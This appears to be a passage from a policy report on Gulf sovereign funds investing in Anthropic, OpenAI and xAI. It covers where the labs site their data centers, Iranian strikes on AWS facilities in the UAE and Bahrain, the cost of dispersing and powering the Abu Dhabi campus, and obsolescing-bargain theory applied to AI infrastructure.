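| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA | One of more than a dozen investors |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX | Co-leader |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX and QIA | Participants |
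| November 2026 | $107.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | MGX | Bought more shares in the listing |

QIA's reasons for investing in Anthropic in 2025 were commercial. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and for writing software. QIA invested again in May 2026, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Varghese reports that MGX said the May money would pay for computing and safety research, and does not mention any facility in the UAE.

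MGX's role in Anthropic's fundraising shrank during 2026, whereas Anthropic should have become more dependent on MGX if soft power grows with each round. MGX co-led the February round, but ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026) names four American investment firms as leaders of the May round and six other investors as co-leaders. The only sovereign investor among these ten was GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Cloud companies supplied $15 billion of the round, which they had promised earlier. Amodei had worried that Anthropic would have to make concessions to raise the largest sums, but its largest private round included Gulf funds only in minor roles.

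Amodei also seems to have overestimated how much Anthropic needed the money. The company's October 2026 prospectus shows that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had used up only about $9.4 billion, less than the $13 billion it raised in September 2025. But he could not have known in July 2025 how fast revenue would grow, and the unspent cash was still useful because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a customer that has $130 billion.

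### Where Anthropic's computing is

Anthropic has not announced a data center in the Gulf, and it discloses no commitment to rent one in its prospectus. The contracts for which it names a location are for sites in the United States and Norway.

| Arrangement | Location | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | West Virginia | 460 MW, about $45 billion over six years |
| Lambda, an American cloud company | Nueces County, Texas | $35 billion |
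| Volta Infra Holdings, a start-up | Norway | $10 billion over six years |
| Preliminary leases for sites Anthropic would run | United States | More than 1 GW in total |
| Theseus Infrastructure, with Macquarie and GIC | United States first | Not disclosed |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* reports the Lambda contract, with the headline figure in Singapore dollars. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* describes the Nscale and Volta deals. The leases are the least certain entry. Iraq Sun's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*, citing the technology news site The Information, reported more than a dozen preliminary agreements in June 2026.

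The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US* describes two jobs arranging data centers, one in London covering much of Europe and one in Sydney covering Australia. Anthropic has so far chosen democracies outside the United States, which fits Amodei's stated reason for avoiding the Gulf. These countries also have large cloud markets or cheap power, so a company with no political objections might have started in the same places.

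Theseus is the most useful comparison with a Gulf deal because a state investor is helping to pay for the buildings. Anthropic announced the venture in 2026 with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the asset-management arm of the Australian group Macquarie. GIC and funds that Macquarie manages will own the platform and provide most of the equity for each project, and Anthropic will rent the sites under long-term agreements. GIC had also co-led Anthropic's May funding round, but the first sites will be in the United States. Singapore has little spare land or power, so GIC had much less reason than a Gulf fund to ask for facilities at home.

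MGX has made a similar investment itself. According to Varghese, it plans up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, and Mistral, a French AI developer, and Mistral will get priority access. Abu Dhabi evidently does not insist that every lab it finances build in the Gulf.

Some Gulf money is also reaching Anthropic's American sites. Mint's *Anthropic eyes second $45 billion Nscale deal* reports that the Abu Dhabi Investment Council, a state investor, joined a $3.36 billion financing of Nscale. Nscale owns the West Virginia project, but it said in its September prospectus that it did not yet have binding commitments for the money to build Anthropic's site.

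Anthropic's largest contracts are harder to tie to a location. The company has promised to spend $111 billion with Google and $31 billion with Microsoft, according to thezvi's account of the prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also lists at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, xAI's parent, by 2029. Google, Amazon and Microsoft run data centers in many countries. Microsoft already offers Anthropic's models from its UAE sites, which gives Anthropic some presence in the Gulf through a supplier. But Microsoft's business there began long before MGX bought Anthropic shares.

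Anthropic's American investors have gained much closer commercial ties with the company than its Gulf investors have. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing worth at least $252 billion in total. Nvidia has also bought shares, and Anthropic has agreed to rent large numbers of Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda, both of which Nvidia backs. These companies probably invested partly to win a customer, as Humain did with Luma. Investments from companies that sell computing seem to affect where a lab buys it. MGX does not sell computing to Anthropic, although its co-founder G42 could.

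### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI and xAI share MGX as an investor with Anthropic, and both have planned data centers in the Gulf.

| Company | Gulf shareholders | Planned Gulf site | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi | Sales partnership with G42 in 2023, before MGX existed |
| xAI | MGX, QIA and Humain | Saudi site with Humain | Data-center agreement in November 2025, three months before Humain announced its investment |
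| Anthropic | MGX and QIA | None announced | Refusal of Saudi money in 2024, then QIA's investment in 2025 |

The table contains six pairings of a Gulf investor with a lab. Only two of them, MGX with OpenAI and Humain with xAI, came with a planned site in the investor's own country. QIA has bought shares in two of the labs, and neither has announced a large site in Qatar. xAI's announced project is in Saudi Arabia, though MGX is also a shareholder.

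MGX is an especially useful comparison because it backs all three labs. It co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese. Its connection to G42, the builder of Stargate UAE, is the same whichever lab it invests in. The outcomes must therefore differ because of something other than the investor, such as the amount invested or differences between the labs.

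The labs differ in several ways that could matter. OpenAI had a program to sell data centers and services to governments, and OpenAI itself proposed exchanging infrastructure for investment. Musk had a Saudi partner willing to design and build data centers with him. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI were on the presidential trip during which Washington announced its Gulf deals. Anthropic had poor access to the dealmaking and had publicly opposed its main result, large AI clusters in the region. Since July 2026 it has also lacked the exemption that lets OpenAI and xAI bring advanced chips into the UAE without a license. This may be as much a result of Anthropic's policy as a cause of it, because a company with no plans to build in Abu Dhabi had little reason to ask for an exemption.

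Smaller developers, most clearly Luma, have more often combined a Gulf partner with computing in the Gulf. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reports that Humain will also set aside at least 50 megawatts for the next models of Cohere, a Canadian developer. That is as much as the first phase of xAI's Saudi project and a large amount for a company of Cohere's size.

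### What three companies can show

A lab can take Gulf money without agreeing to build in the Gulf. Anthropic took money from two Gulf states over 14 months and has announced no site in either.

Gulf money may make a Gulf site more likely despite one counterexample, but three labs are too few to test this. Suppose a frontier lab has a 40 percent chance of planning a Gulf site without Gulf investors and a 70 percent chance with them, which would be a large effect. If the labs decide independently, exactly two of three would plan sites 44 percent of the time when the money has this effect and 29 percent of the time when it has none. The observed result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the effect is real. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the effect was real should raise that to about 60 percent.

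All three labs in the comparison accepted Gulf money, so the record can show which kinds of lab built in the Gulf after taking investment, but not what OpenAI or xAI would have done without it. The order of events helps little, since a lab and a fund may discuss shares long before they announce anything.

Pressures unrelated to shareholders could still change where Anthropic builds. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans oppose AI data centers near their homes. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) argues that opposition and overloaded power grids are pushing American companies to look abroad. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that opponents of data centers have become better organized, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If Anthropic rented a site in Abu Dhabi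 in 2028, the explanation could be MGX's shares or a shortage of American power.

In October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned Gulf governments and funds to give "no finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI companies that Iran accuses of aiding attacks, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The warning covers share purchases as well as buildings, so a Gulf state can no longer assume that limiting itself to a financial stake keeps it out of the conflict.

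### Whether the stock market weakens the pressure

Amodei's worry about soft power depended on Anthropic needing private investors for its next round. In November 2026 the company gained another way to raise money by selling shares to the public. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Amodei had estimated that at least $100 billion of capital was available in the Gulf, and Anthropic and its founders raised more than that in this one sale.

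The total includes $26 billion from a private placement, a sale of shares to selected buyers at the same price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) names Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers. Press accounts of the placement do not name a Gulf fund. MGX bought in the public offering, on the same terms as other investors.

Gulf investors also have little formal power over Anthropic. A single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times. MGX's $20 billion gain implies that it holds at least 1.5 percent of the company's existing shares, and its stake was below the 5 percent disclosure threshold in October. The main concern in the memo, however, was soft power, which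 works through a company's hope of future money.

Anthropic may need more Gulf money. By thezvi's count, it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, much of it over seven to ten years. It raised about $105 billion from its listing, not counting about $2 billion of shares that the founders sold. Together with its cash from June, that would total about $237 billion, less than a third of the commitments, so revenue has to cover the rest.

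Spread evenly over ten years, $800 billion of computing would cost $80 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $81 billion in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That would cover its computing but almost nothing else, so its plans depend on further growth. If growth stalled, ordinary investors would probably be less willing to buy new shares just when Anthropic needed to sell them. State funds with long horizons would then be among the few buyers left, with more bargaining power than they had in any of the 2026 rounds.

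The listing also ends Anthropic's ability to choose its shareholders. In 2024 it could refuse Saudi money, but Saudi Arabia's PIF can now buy shares on Nasdaq without the company's consent. The money would go to whoever sold the shares, so the PIF would gain little of the influence that comes from financing a company directly. A large shareholder could still pressure management by selling or threatening to sell, which could lower the price of the stock that employees hold and that Anthropic would use to raise money.

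## How much has been built, and what did the Iran war change?

By early December 2026, the largest Gulf data center projects consisted of one nearly finished stage in Abu Dhabi, a new construction site on the Red Sea and many plans. Iran's attacks only partly explain why so little was finished, because the builders had scheduled little of the promised capacity to open before 2027.

### The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi

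The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are the only part of the 5-gigawatt campus with a delivery date, and the developer has not moved it. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as the end of the year. Khazna, G42's data center builder, told Bloomberg in September that the stage would start in the fourth quarter and that the war had not reduced customer demand. In early October, an executive at a state AI company said work had "never stopped", according to the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, which described the stage as almost finished. EconoTimes still described the opening as upcoming in late October, two months before the deadline.

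A developer can finish a building and connect its power before anyone installs chips, and the chips can then sit idle until a customer signs. In Abu Dhabi, the main uncertainty is the customer. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* relays a September report in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not signed a lease, although it was due to take about 20 percent of the 5-gigawatt campus, a share equal to all of Stargate UAE. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI замразява мегасделка за дата център в Абу Даби*, a Bulgarian summary of the same report, security risk had slowed the talks. OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress" in the UAE, but did not mention a lease.

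A less worrying explanation is that Oracle would sign the lease in Abu Dhabi, if the partners copy the arrangement at the American Stargate site in Abilene, where Oracle rents the buildings and sells the computing to OpenAI. But the Journal described OpenAI as the expected tenant, and OpenAI was willing to sign elsewhere. In August it took a 20-year lease on a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

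The Ohio deal also shows that before construction starts, a builder normally needs protection against losing its tenant. Lenders worried about what the site would be worth if OpenAI left, so Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of lost value on the first 5 gigawatts. Nvidia would pay after the developer had tried to find another tenant and then to sell. No company has announced a similar guarantee in Abu Dhabi. G42 can apparently build without one because it has state backing, so the Emirati side would be left with an empty building if no tenant came.

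OpenAI began to guarantee inference inside the UAE around August, before the campus's first stage was due to open, so it must have used other machines at least at the start. The service is therefore not evidence of who will use the campus. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had scaled back other foreign Stargate sites and that the campus had reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

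### What Humain has running, building and planning

Humain's plans are larger than G42's and at an earlier stage. The table sorts the projects that Humain or its contractors described in the second half of 2026, along with the older partnerships.

| Stage | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Some machines with AMD and Cisco, total not disclosed | Since August 2026 or earlier |
| Chips due for installation | 14 MW of Blackwell systems, then 70 MW of Vera Rubin | Late 2026, then from mid-2027 |
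| Under construction | 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast | In phases from late 2027 |
| Out to tender | 100 MW in Riyadh, with an option for 200 MW | None given |
| Plans | 1.4 GW more at Oxagon, 2 GW for Project Halo, 500 MW with xAI | Up to 2034 |

Chips from the second row could go into buildings in the rows below, so the figures do not add up to a total. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported the start of building at Oxagon on September 1. The first phase is 360 megawatts, of which Humain has begun 100. Its preliminary agreement with Nebius, the site's first customer, covers up to half of that, as Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reported. Humain has also named an infrastructure contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus, but on what MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) calls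 an early-involvement basis, which usually means the contractor advises on the design before the two sides fix a price.

Humain's 2027 target, which EnterpriseAM gives as 1.7 gigawatts, looks out of reach. The 100 megawatts under construction are 6 percent of that, and adding the Riyadh site at its larger size brings the total to 18 percent. Humain says the work is on schedule, and it could have other sites that it has not described or rent space from other developers.

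Most of a data centre's cost lies outside the building contract. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract for design, equipment and construction at $1 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Stargate UAE's full cost is about $30 billion for one gigawatt, and the Journal puts the servers and infrastructure for a gigawatt at $50 billion or more. On these figures, a Gulf state can pay for the building with a fifth to a third of the total, but the rest, mostly chips, depends on export permission and customers. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned in Bloomberg's report that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the huge projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers in it.

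Amazon's plans in Saudi Arabia have become more concrete and much smaller. In 2025, Amazon and Humain spoke of 150,000 chips for their AI Zone in Riyadh. Amazon now says it will have up to 50 megawatts there by 2028, enough for 20,000 to 26,000 Blackwell chips, or about a sixth of the original figure. Microsoft said its Saudi cloud region, which is for ordinary cloud services as well as AI, would open to customers in November 2026.

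### How this compares with the United States

A single American site runs several times as much computing as the whole first stage in Abu Dhabi. Colossus 2, which SpaceX built in Memphis for its AI division, was the largest operating AI data center in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, according to the research institute Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. SpaceX puts the site at more than 1.2 gigawatts. American announcements need the same caution as Gulf ones, however, because it is unclear how much of SpaceX's installed equipment around Memphis has power, according to Skidmore (2026), *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*.

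| | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2, running in September 2026 | About 946 MW |
| First stage of Stargate UAE, nearly finished | 200 MW |
| Humain's first batch of Blackwell chips, due in late 2026 | 14 MW |
| Microsoft's 2025 chip approval for the UAE | 14–19 MW |

The three Gulf entries total about 230 megawatts, a quarter of Colossus 2, even if all of them are running by New Year. This total excludes G42's older machines and Humain's existing ones, whose size is unknown. If the United States had only ten sites as large as Colossus 2, 230 megawatts would be about 2.4 percent of the American total. The American total is probably higher, because Microsoft alone has up to 12.7 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, based on its reported plan to more than triple its capacity to 38 gigawatts by 2032.

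Electricity use provides a check that does not rely on announcements. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centers worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, and that the United States accounted for 45 percent of that, or about 187 TWh. Data centers in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, or 1.6 percent of the 2024 American figure. These totals include bank servers and ordinary websites, so they are weak evidence about AI alone, but they point to a similar share. Only a low single-digit percentage of frontier computing has moved to the Gulf so far.

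The Gulf's share of AI computing capacity may not grow quickly even if every Gulf plan succeeds. The UAE campus and Humain's goal for 2034 together come to about 11 gigawatts, while a single OpenAI lease in Ohio is for 10.

Gulf governments advertise speed as their main advantage. Andrea Zanon, a consultant writing in The National, argues that state bodies in the UAE plan power plants, lines and demand together, while American projects holding 2,300 gigawatts of capacity wait for grid connections. Colossus 2, an American counterexample, opened in January 2026 and had reached 946 megawatts by September, while Abu Dhabi's first 200 megawatts will have taken about a year and a half from the announcement. SpaceX avoided the wait by running its own gas turbines, and environmental and civil rights groups threatened to sue over 27 of them that they said had no permits. Few American developers can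 or will generate their own power this way, so Zanon's comparison may still hold for the average project.

### The Emirati money in American data centers

Under the bargain, the UAE promised to match its data centers at home with investment in American ones. A September Reuters story, carried by The Straits Times, described this promise as given in return for Nvidia chips but reported no amounts. The 2025 announcements do not name an auditor or require either government to publish a running total, but outsiders can list the investments that might count.

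| Investor and project | Money | Problem with counting it |
|---|---|---|
| MGX in the American Stargate | About $7 billion promised in January 2025 | Older than the matching promise |
| MGX, with BlackRock, Microsoft and others, in Aligned Data Centers | Purchase of the company, plus $5 billion to expand it | The purchase added no capacity, and others share the cost |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Council in Nscale | Part of a $3.36 billion financing | Nscale also builds outside the United States |
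| Core42 at Lake Mariner, New York | Rent on about 70 MW | Older than the promise, and Core42 is a tenant |
| Masdar, an Abu Dhabi clean-energy company | About $3 billion spent, $20 billion planned | Power plants, not data centers |

Core42 is the clearest case of an Emirati company running AI machines in the United States. In December 2024 the American company TeraWulf announced ten-year leases to Core42 at its Lake Mariner site. G42 also paid for supercomputers with Cerebras, including the one in Santa Clara. If Washington counts rented space, which the White House wording "invest in, build, or finance" could allow, Lake Mariner alone would match about a third of the first stage in Abu Dhabi by size.

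If Emirati investors had paid all of the $7 billion for Stargate, all of the $5 billion for Aligned's expansion and all of Nscale's financing, they would have spent about $15 billion. That exceeds the roughly $6 billion cost of the first 200 megawatts and is half of what the full gigawatt would cost. The real Emirati share must be lower, since two of the three have other investors. Including the purchase of Aligned itself could change the comparison. Press reports valued the company at about $40 billion, with more than 5 gigawatts of sites running or planned. A generous count would credit the UAE with all of that capacity because MGX is a part-owner, which would match the size of the whole Abu Dhabi campus even though the UAE had not caused anyone to build a new data center.

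Masdar's American investment helps meet the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge to the American economy, which is separate from the AI bargains. In November 2026 it opened a $950 million solar and battery complex in California, which it owns jointly with another investor (WAM, 2026, *Masdar strengthens US presence with Lockhart project completion*). It is also unclear whether buying shares in AI companies counts toward the bargains. Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining OpenAI's next funding round, of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*), but OpenAI could spend that money on American data centers, on salaries or in Abu Dhabi.

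Washington has had no audit, but it has had the power to delay chip licenses, as it reportedly did in 2025. G42's exemption leaves the Commerce Department with fewer licenses to withhold until April 2027. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote in October that his country's commitments "remain firm", but he gave no total in the passage that EnterpriseAM quotes.

### The attacks on Amazon

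The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran. Iran retaliated with missile and drone attacks on Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, fires and power cuts. Some banks lost services.

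Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, clusters of one or more data centers separate enough that a fire or power failure stops only one zone. Customers who keep copies in two zones should lose nothing when one fails. The attacks in Bahrain hit two zones about a month apart, which this design could not withstand. After the first zone was hit, AWS advised customers to move their work to other countries, and most had done so by the time the second failed in April and the region went offline.

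AWS announced on September 15 that it had exhausted every option for recovering what remained in Bahrain (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). In the UAE, it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS promised an update in the coming months on replacing the Emirati equipment and another in early 2027 on Bahrain.

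The loss exposes a conflict in the Gulf's case for local computing, because the best protection against missiles is a copy in another country. A customer who follows a strict data residency rule has to keep every copy within range of the same attacker. After a strike, a developer can send its model again, but the customer's own records can be lost for good.

In late March, after Iran had hit data centers, its Revolutionary Guard Corps published a list of 18 companies it called possible targets, including American technology firms and G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. The video included a purported map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed the site's location to Reuters. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

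The fighting eased after April but did not end. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them, Bloomberg reported.

In October Iranian officials renewed the threats. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centers and AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's Press TV, added undersea cables to the list. In his October 18 warning to Gulf governments and funds, Ghalibaf also announced that a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" was coming, according to AhlulBayt News Agency's *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*. The Persian-language site Gooya News pointed out that he named no company and did not explain how the body would punish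 anyone. The authority may never exist, but Iran had already struck Amazon, so investors could not treat the threat as empty.

The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen aligned with Iran, sharply increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia in the autumn and forced the kingdom to postpone its main investment conference.

### The plan to spread out the campus

Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was revising the design of the 5-gigawatt campus, citing six unnamed people familiar with the matter, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of one 26-square-kilometer site, and that officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings. Two said the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. Three mentioned interceptors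 and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling.

G42, however, told Reuters on the record that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. It neither confirmed nor denied a dispersed design. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or how the changes would affect cost and timing.

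The two accounts agree best on the first gigawatt. Reuters' sources expected it to go ahead at the original site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts, which nobody has started to build, would move. The redesign therefore means abandoning little existing work, and the UAE may also have welcomed a reason to delay capacity that had no tenants.

Foreign companies have mostly kept to existing plans and said little about new ones. EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects has continued without broad stoppages, though insurance costs have risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some supplies. In September Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment by 2030, of which only $2 billion was new. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centers, said the boards of several international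 developers had become more cautious. He also warned against treating the war as the main factor, because the projects would need enough customers even in peacetime.

### What dispersal costs

Spreading out a campus affects training and inference very differently. It slows training but does not rule it out. In training, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips combine their results before the next step. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, with 2 bytes of results for each, so two sites must exchange 2 terabytes at every step. That would take 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. If a step takes 4 seconds inside one building and the chips wait for the exchange, the run takes 40 percent longer. Engineers can reduce the delay by computing during the exchange or combining results less often, and Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

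A developer could also keep each training run at one site and use a smaller cluster. At the rates estimated earlier for Stargate UAE's first stage, five scattered 200-megawatt sites could each complete a run of 10^27 operations in about five months, compared with about one month for a single one-gigawatt site.

Dispersal hardly affects inference, because each site can hold complete copies of the model and distances inside the UAE add only a few milliseconds of delay. A dispersed campus would therefore be better suited to answering requests than to training frontier models. If the UAE hoped to host the largest training runs, the war has made that less likely.

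Zanon points out that every site also needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. If backup generators come in 50-megawatt units and each site keeps one spare, a 1-gigawatt site needs 21 units. Five 200-megawatt sites need five each, or 25 in total, which is 19 percent more generators for the same computing. Each site would also need its own air defenses.

Putting the halls underground protects the chips better than it protects the service, which also depends on cooling and power equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves as heat, and the equipment that releases it has to reach the open air. Power lines and substations are mostly above ground too. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cybersecurity, said in November that protection has to extend to "the substations, cable routes and subsea links", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out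 depends on a united approach* (2026).

The Emirati company Syntex Global AI wants to build a 200-megawatt complex at Al Ain's airport, with hardened underground halls and two independent grid connections, according to Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين*. About 160 to 170 megawatts would power the computers, and the rest would run cooling and other systems. The company aims to start operating in 2028 and had no binding customer commitments when it announced the plan.

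### Finding the electricity

The UAE consumed about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Zanon cites. A one-gigawatt data center running at full load all year uses 8.76 TWh.

| Capacity at full load | Electricity per year | Share of UAE consumption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW (first stage) | 1.8 TWh | 1 percent |
| 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | 8.8 TWh | 5 percent |
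| 5 GW (whole campus) | 43.8 TWh | 25 percent |

Real sites rarely run at full load, which would lower these figures. If the gigawatts count only the computers, cooling would raise them.

The country is building enough new supply for the first gigawatt. Masdar and the state utility EWEC have financed a $6.1 billion project, due in 2027, that combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with batteries. The batteries can store 19 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 1 gigawatt for 19 hours without sun. A second plant, at Al Dhafra, will burn gas to produce 1 gigawatt specifically for data centers and will cost $980 million to build. Together they would cover 2 of the campus's 5 gigawatts if no other customer took the power.

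Dispersing the sites makes it harder to supply electricity, because planners would have to deliver it to several places. The mountains Reuters' sources mentioned are in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, so sites there would need new power lines or their own power plants.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who opposed American data centers in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but expensive, and that it makes the economics of building there "much more challenging". Zanon sees protection as something the UAE can sell. That seems plausible for Emirati ministries and ADNOC, which want their data at home and have few alternatives. An American lab that only wants cheap computing can go to Ohio, and it would expect a discount in the Gulf for the risk of missiles rather than pay extra for protection.

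## Do the deals strengthen the United States, the companies or the Gulf states?

Who gains from the deals depends partly on who has more bargaining power once the money is spent. Before it signs a lease in Abu Dhabi, an American lab can choose a site in Ohio instead. After it has put billions of dollars of machines in the Gulf, leaving is expensive, and its hosts can ask for better terms. A Gulf state that has built a campus for American tenants also loses bargaining power, because it needs those tenants and the chips that Washington lets them bring.

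### How bargaining power shifts

The Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described the *obsolescing bargain* in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. Eden, Lenway and Schuler explain how it works in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (2004). A foreign mining company can choose among several countries and has skills its host lacks, so it gets generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it to another country. Local firms learn the business, and the host becomes less willing to let large profits leave the country. The government then raises taxes, demands a share of the company or seizes the mine.

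Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971. The American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, which had no Chilean allies, got nothing.

Saudi Arabia has benefited from this pattern before. It bought out the American owners of Aramco, its oil company, in stages between 1973 and 1980, and much of its oil was still unextracted when the buyout was complete.

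Vernon's pattern is much weaker outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Host countries could gain power where the technology was mature, but where it kept changing, the original bargain lasted much longer and the company's position could even improve. Vernon had allowed for this. Oil companies, for example, regained some power when drilling moved into deep water and became more difficult.

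AI hardware changes faster than almost anything in Kobrin's sample, which should favor the Americans. The Gulf deals also differ from Vernon's cases in who spends the money. Foreign companies paid for the mines in Chile, whereas the host's own company, G42, is building the data center in Abu Dhabi.

### Which parts of a data center last

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a frontier data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. This is more than the $30 billion that Reuters reported for the Abu Dhabi project. The split matters more here than the total, because the chips lose most of their value within a few years, while the building can stand for decades.

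Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of these servers, gives similar figures for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, a one-gigawatt site would hold about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, which make up $32 billion of the $47 billion total. Electricity would cost $1.3 billion a year, while the hardware would lose $7.8 billion in value a year, about six times as much. At that rate, the racks would be fully depreciated in a little over four years.

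The table uses Epoch AI's costs and assumes that hardware lasts four years and the rest of the site lasts 20 years, each losing value at a steady rate. It also assumes that each new generation of hardware costs the same as the last.

| | Cost at the start | Value after 2 years | Value after 4 years | Total spending over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power equipment, cooling, land | $14 billion | $12.6 billion | $11.2 billion | $14 billion |
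| Chips and other computing hardware | $30 billion | $15 billion | None | $150 billion |
| Whole site | $44 billion | $27.6 billion | $11.2 billion | $164 billion |

The long-lived part of the site is about a third of the initial cost but only 9 percent of the spending over 20 years. Chips still work after four years, so the table overstates how quickly they become useless. If they last six years, the long-lived share of spending rises to about 12 percent, but the host still has to replace most of the site several times.

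Some of the long-lived part would also be useful without American tenants. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites the investment firm Bernstein's estimate that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total cost and transformers 5 percent. At those shares, this equipment would account for nearly $5 billion of the $44 billion, and the UAE could use it to supply homes and factories with electricity. It would have much more trouble finding another use for halls designed around racks of AI chips.

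The Gulf states cannot repeat Saudi Arabia's takeover of Aramco with AI data centers. A government that took over a data center full of American chips would own an asset that loses value, and it would need Washington's permission to replace the chips. The old ones could still answer requests for years but would fall behind in training. The government would also need software and, for closed models, the developer's consent. The United States showed in June 2026 that it could interrupt access to a closed model with a letter to Anthropic.

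### Hostages that keep promises

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that when one company has to invest first, businesses protect themselves with the equivalent of hostages, meaning something valuable that a party loses if it breaks its word. He worked out the theory with numbers in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), and his model applies easily to a data center.

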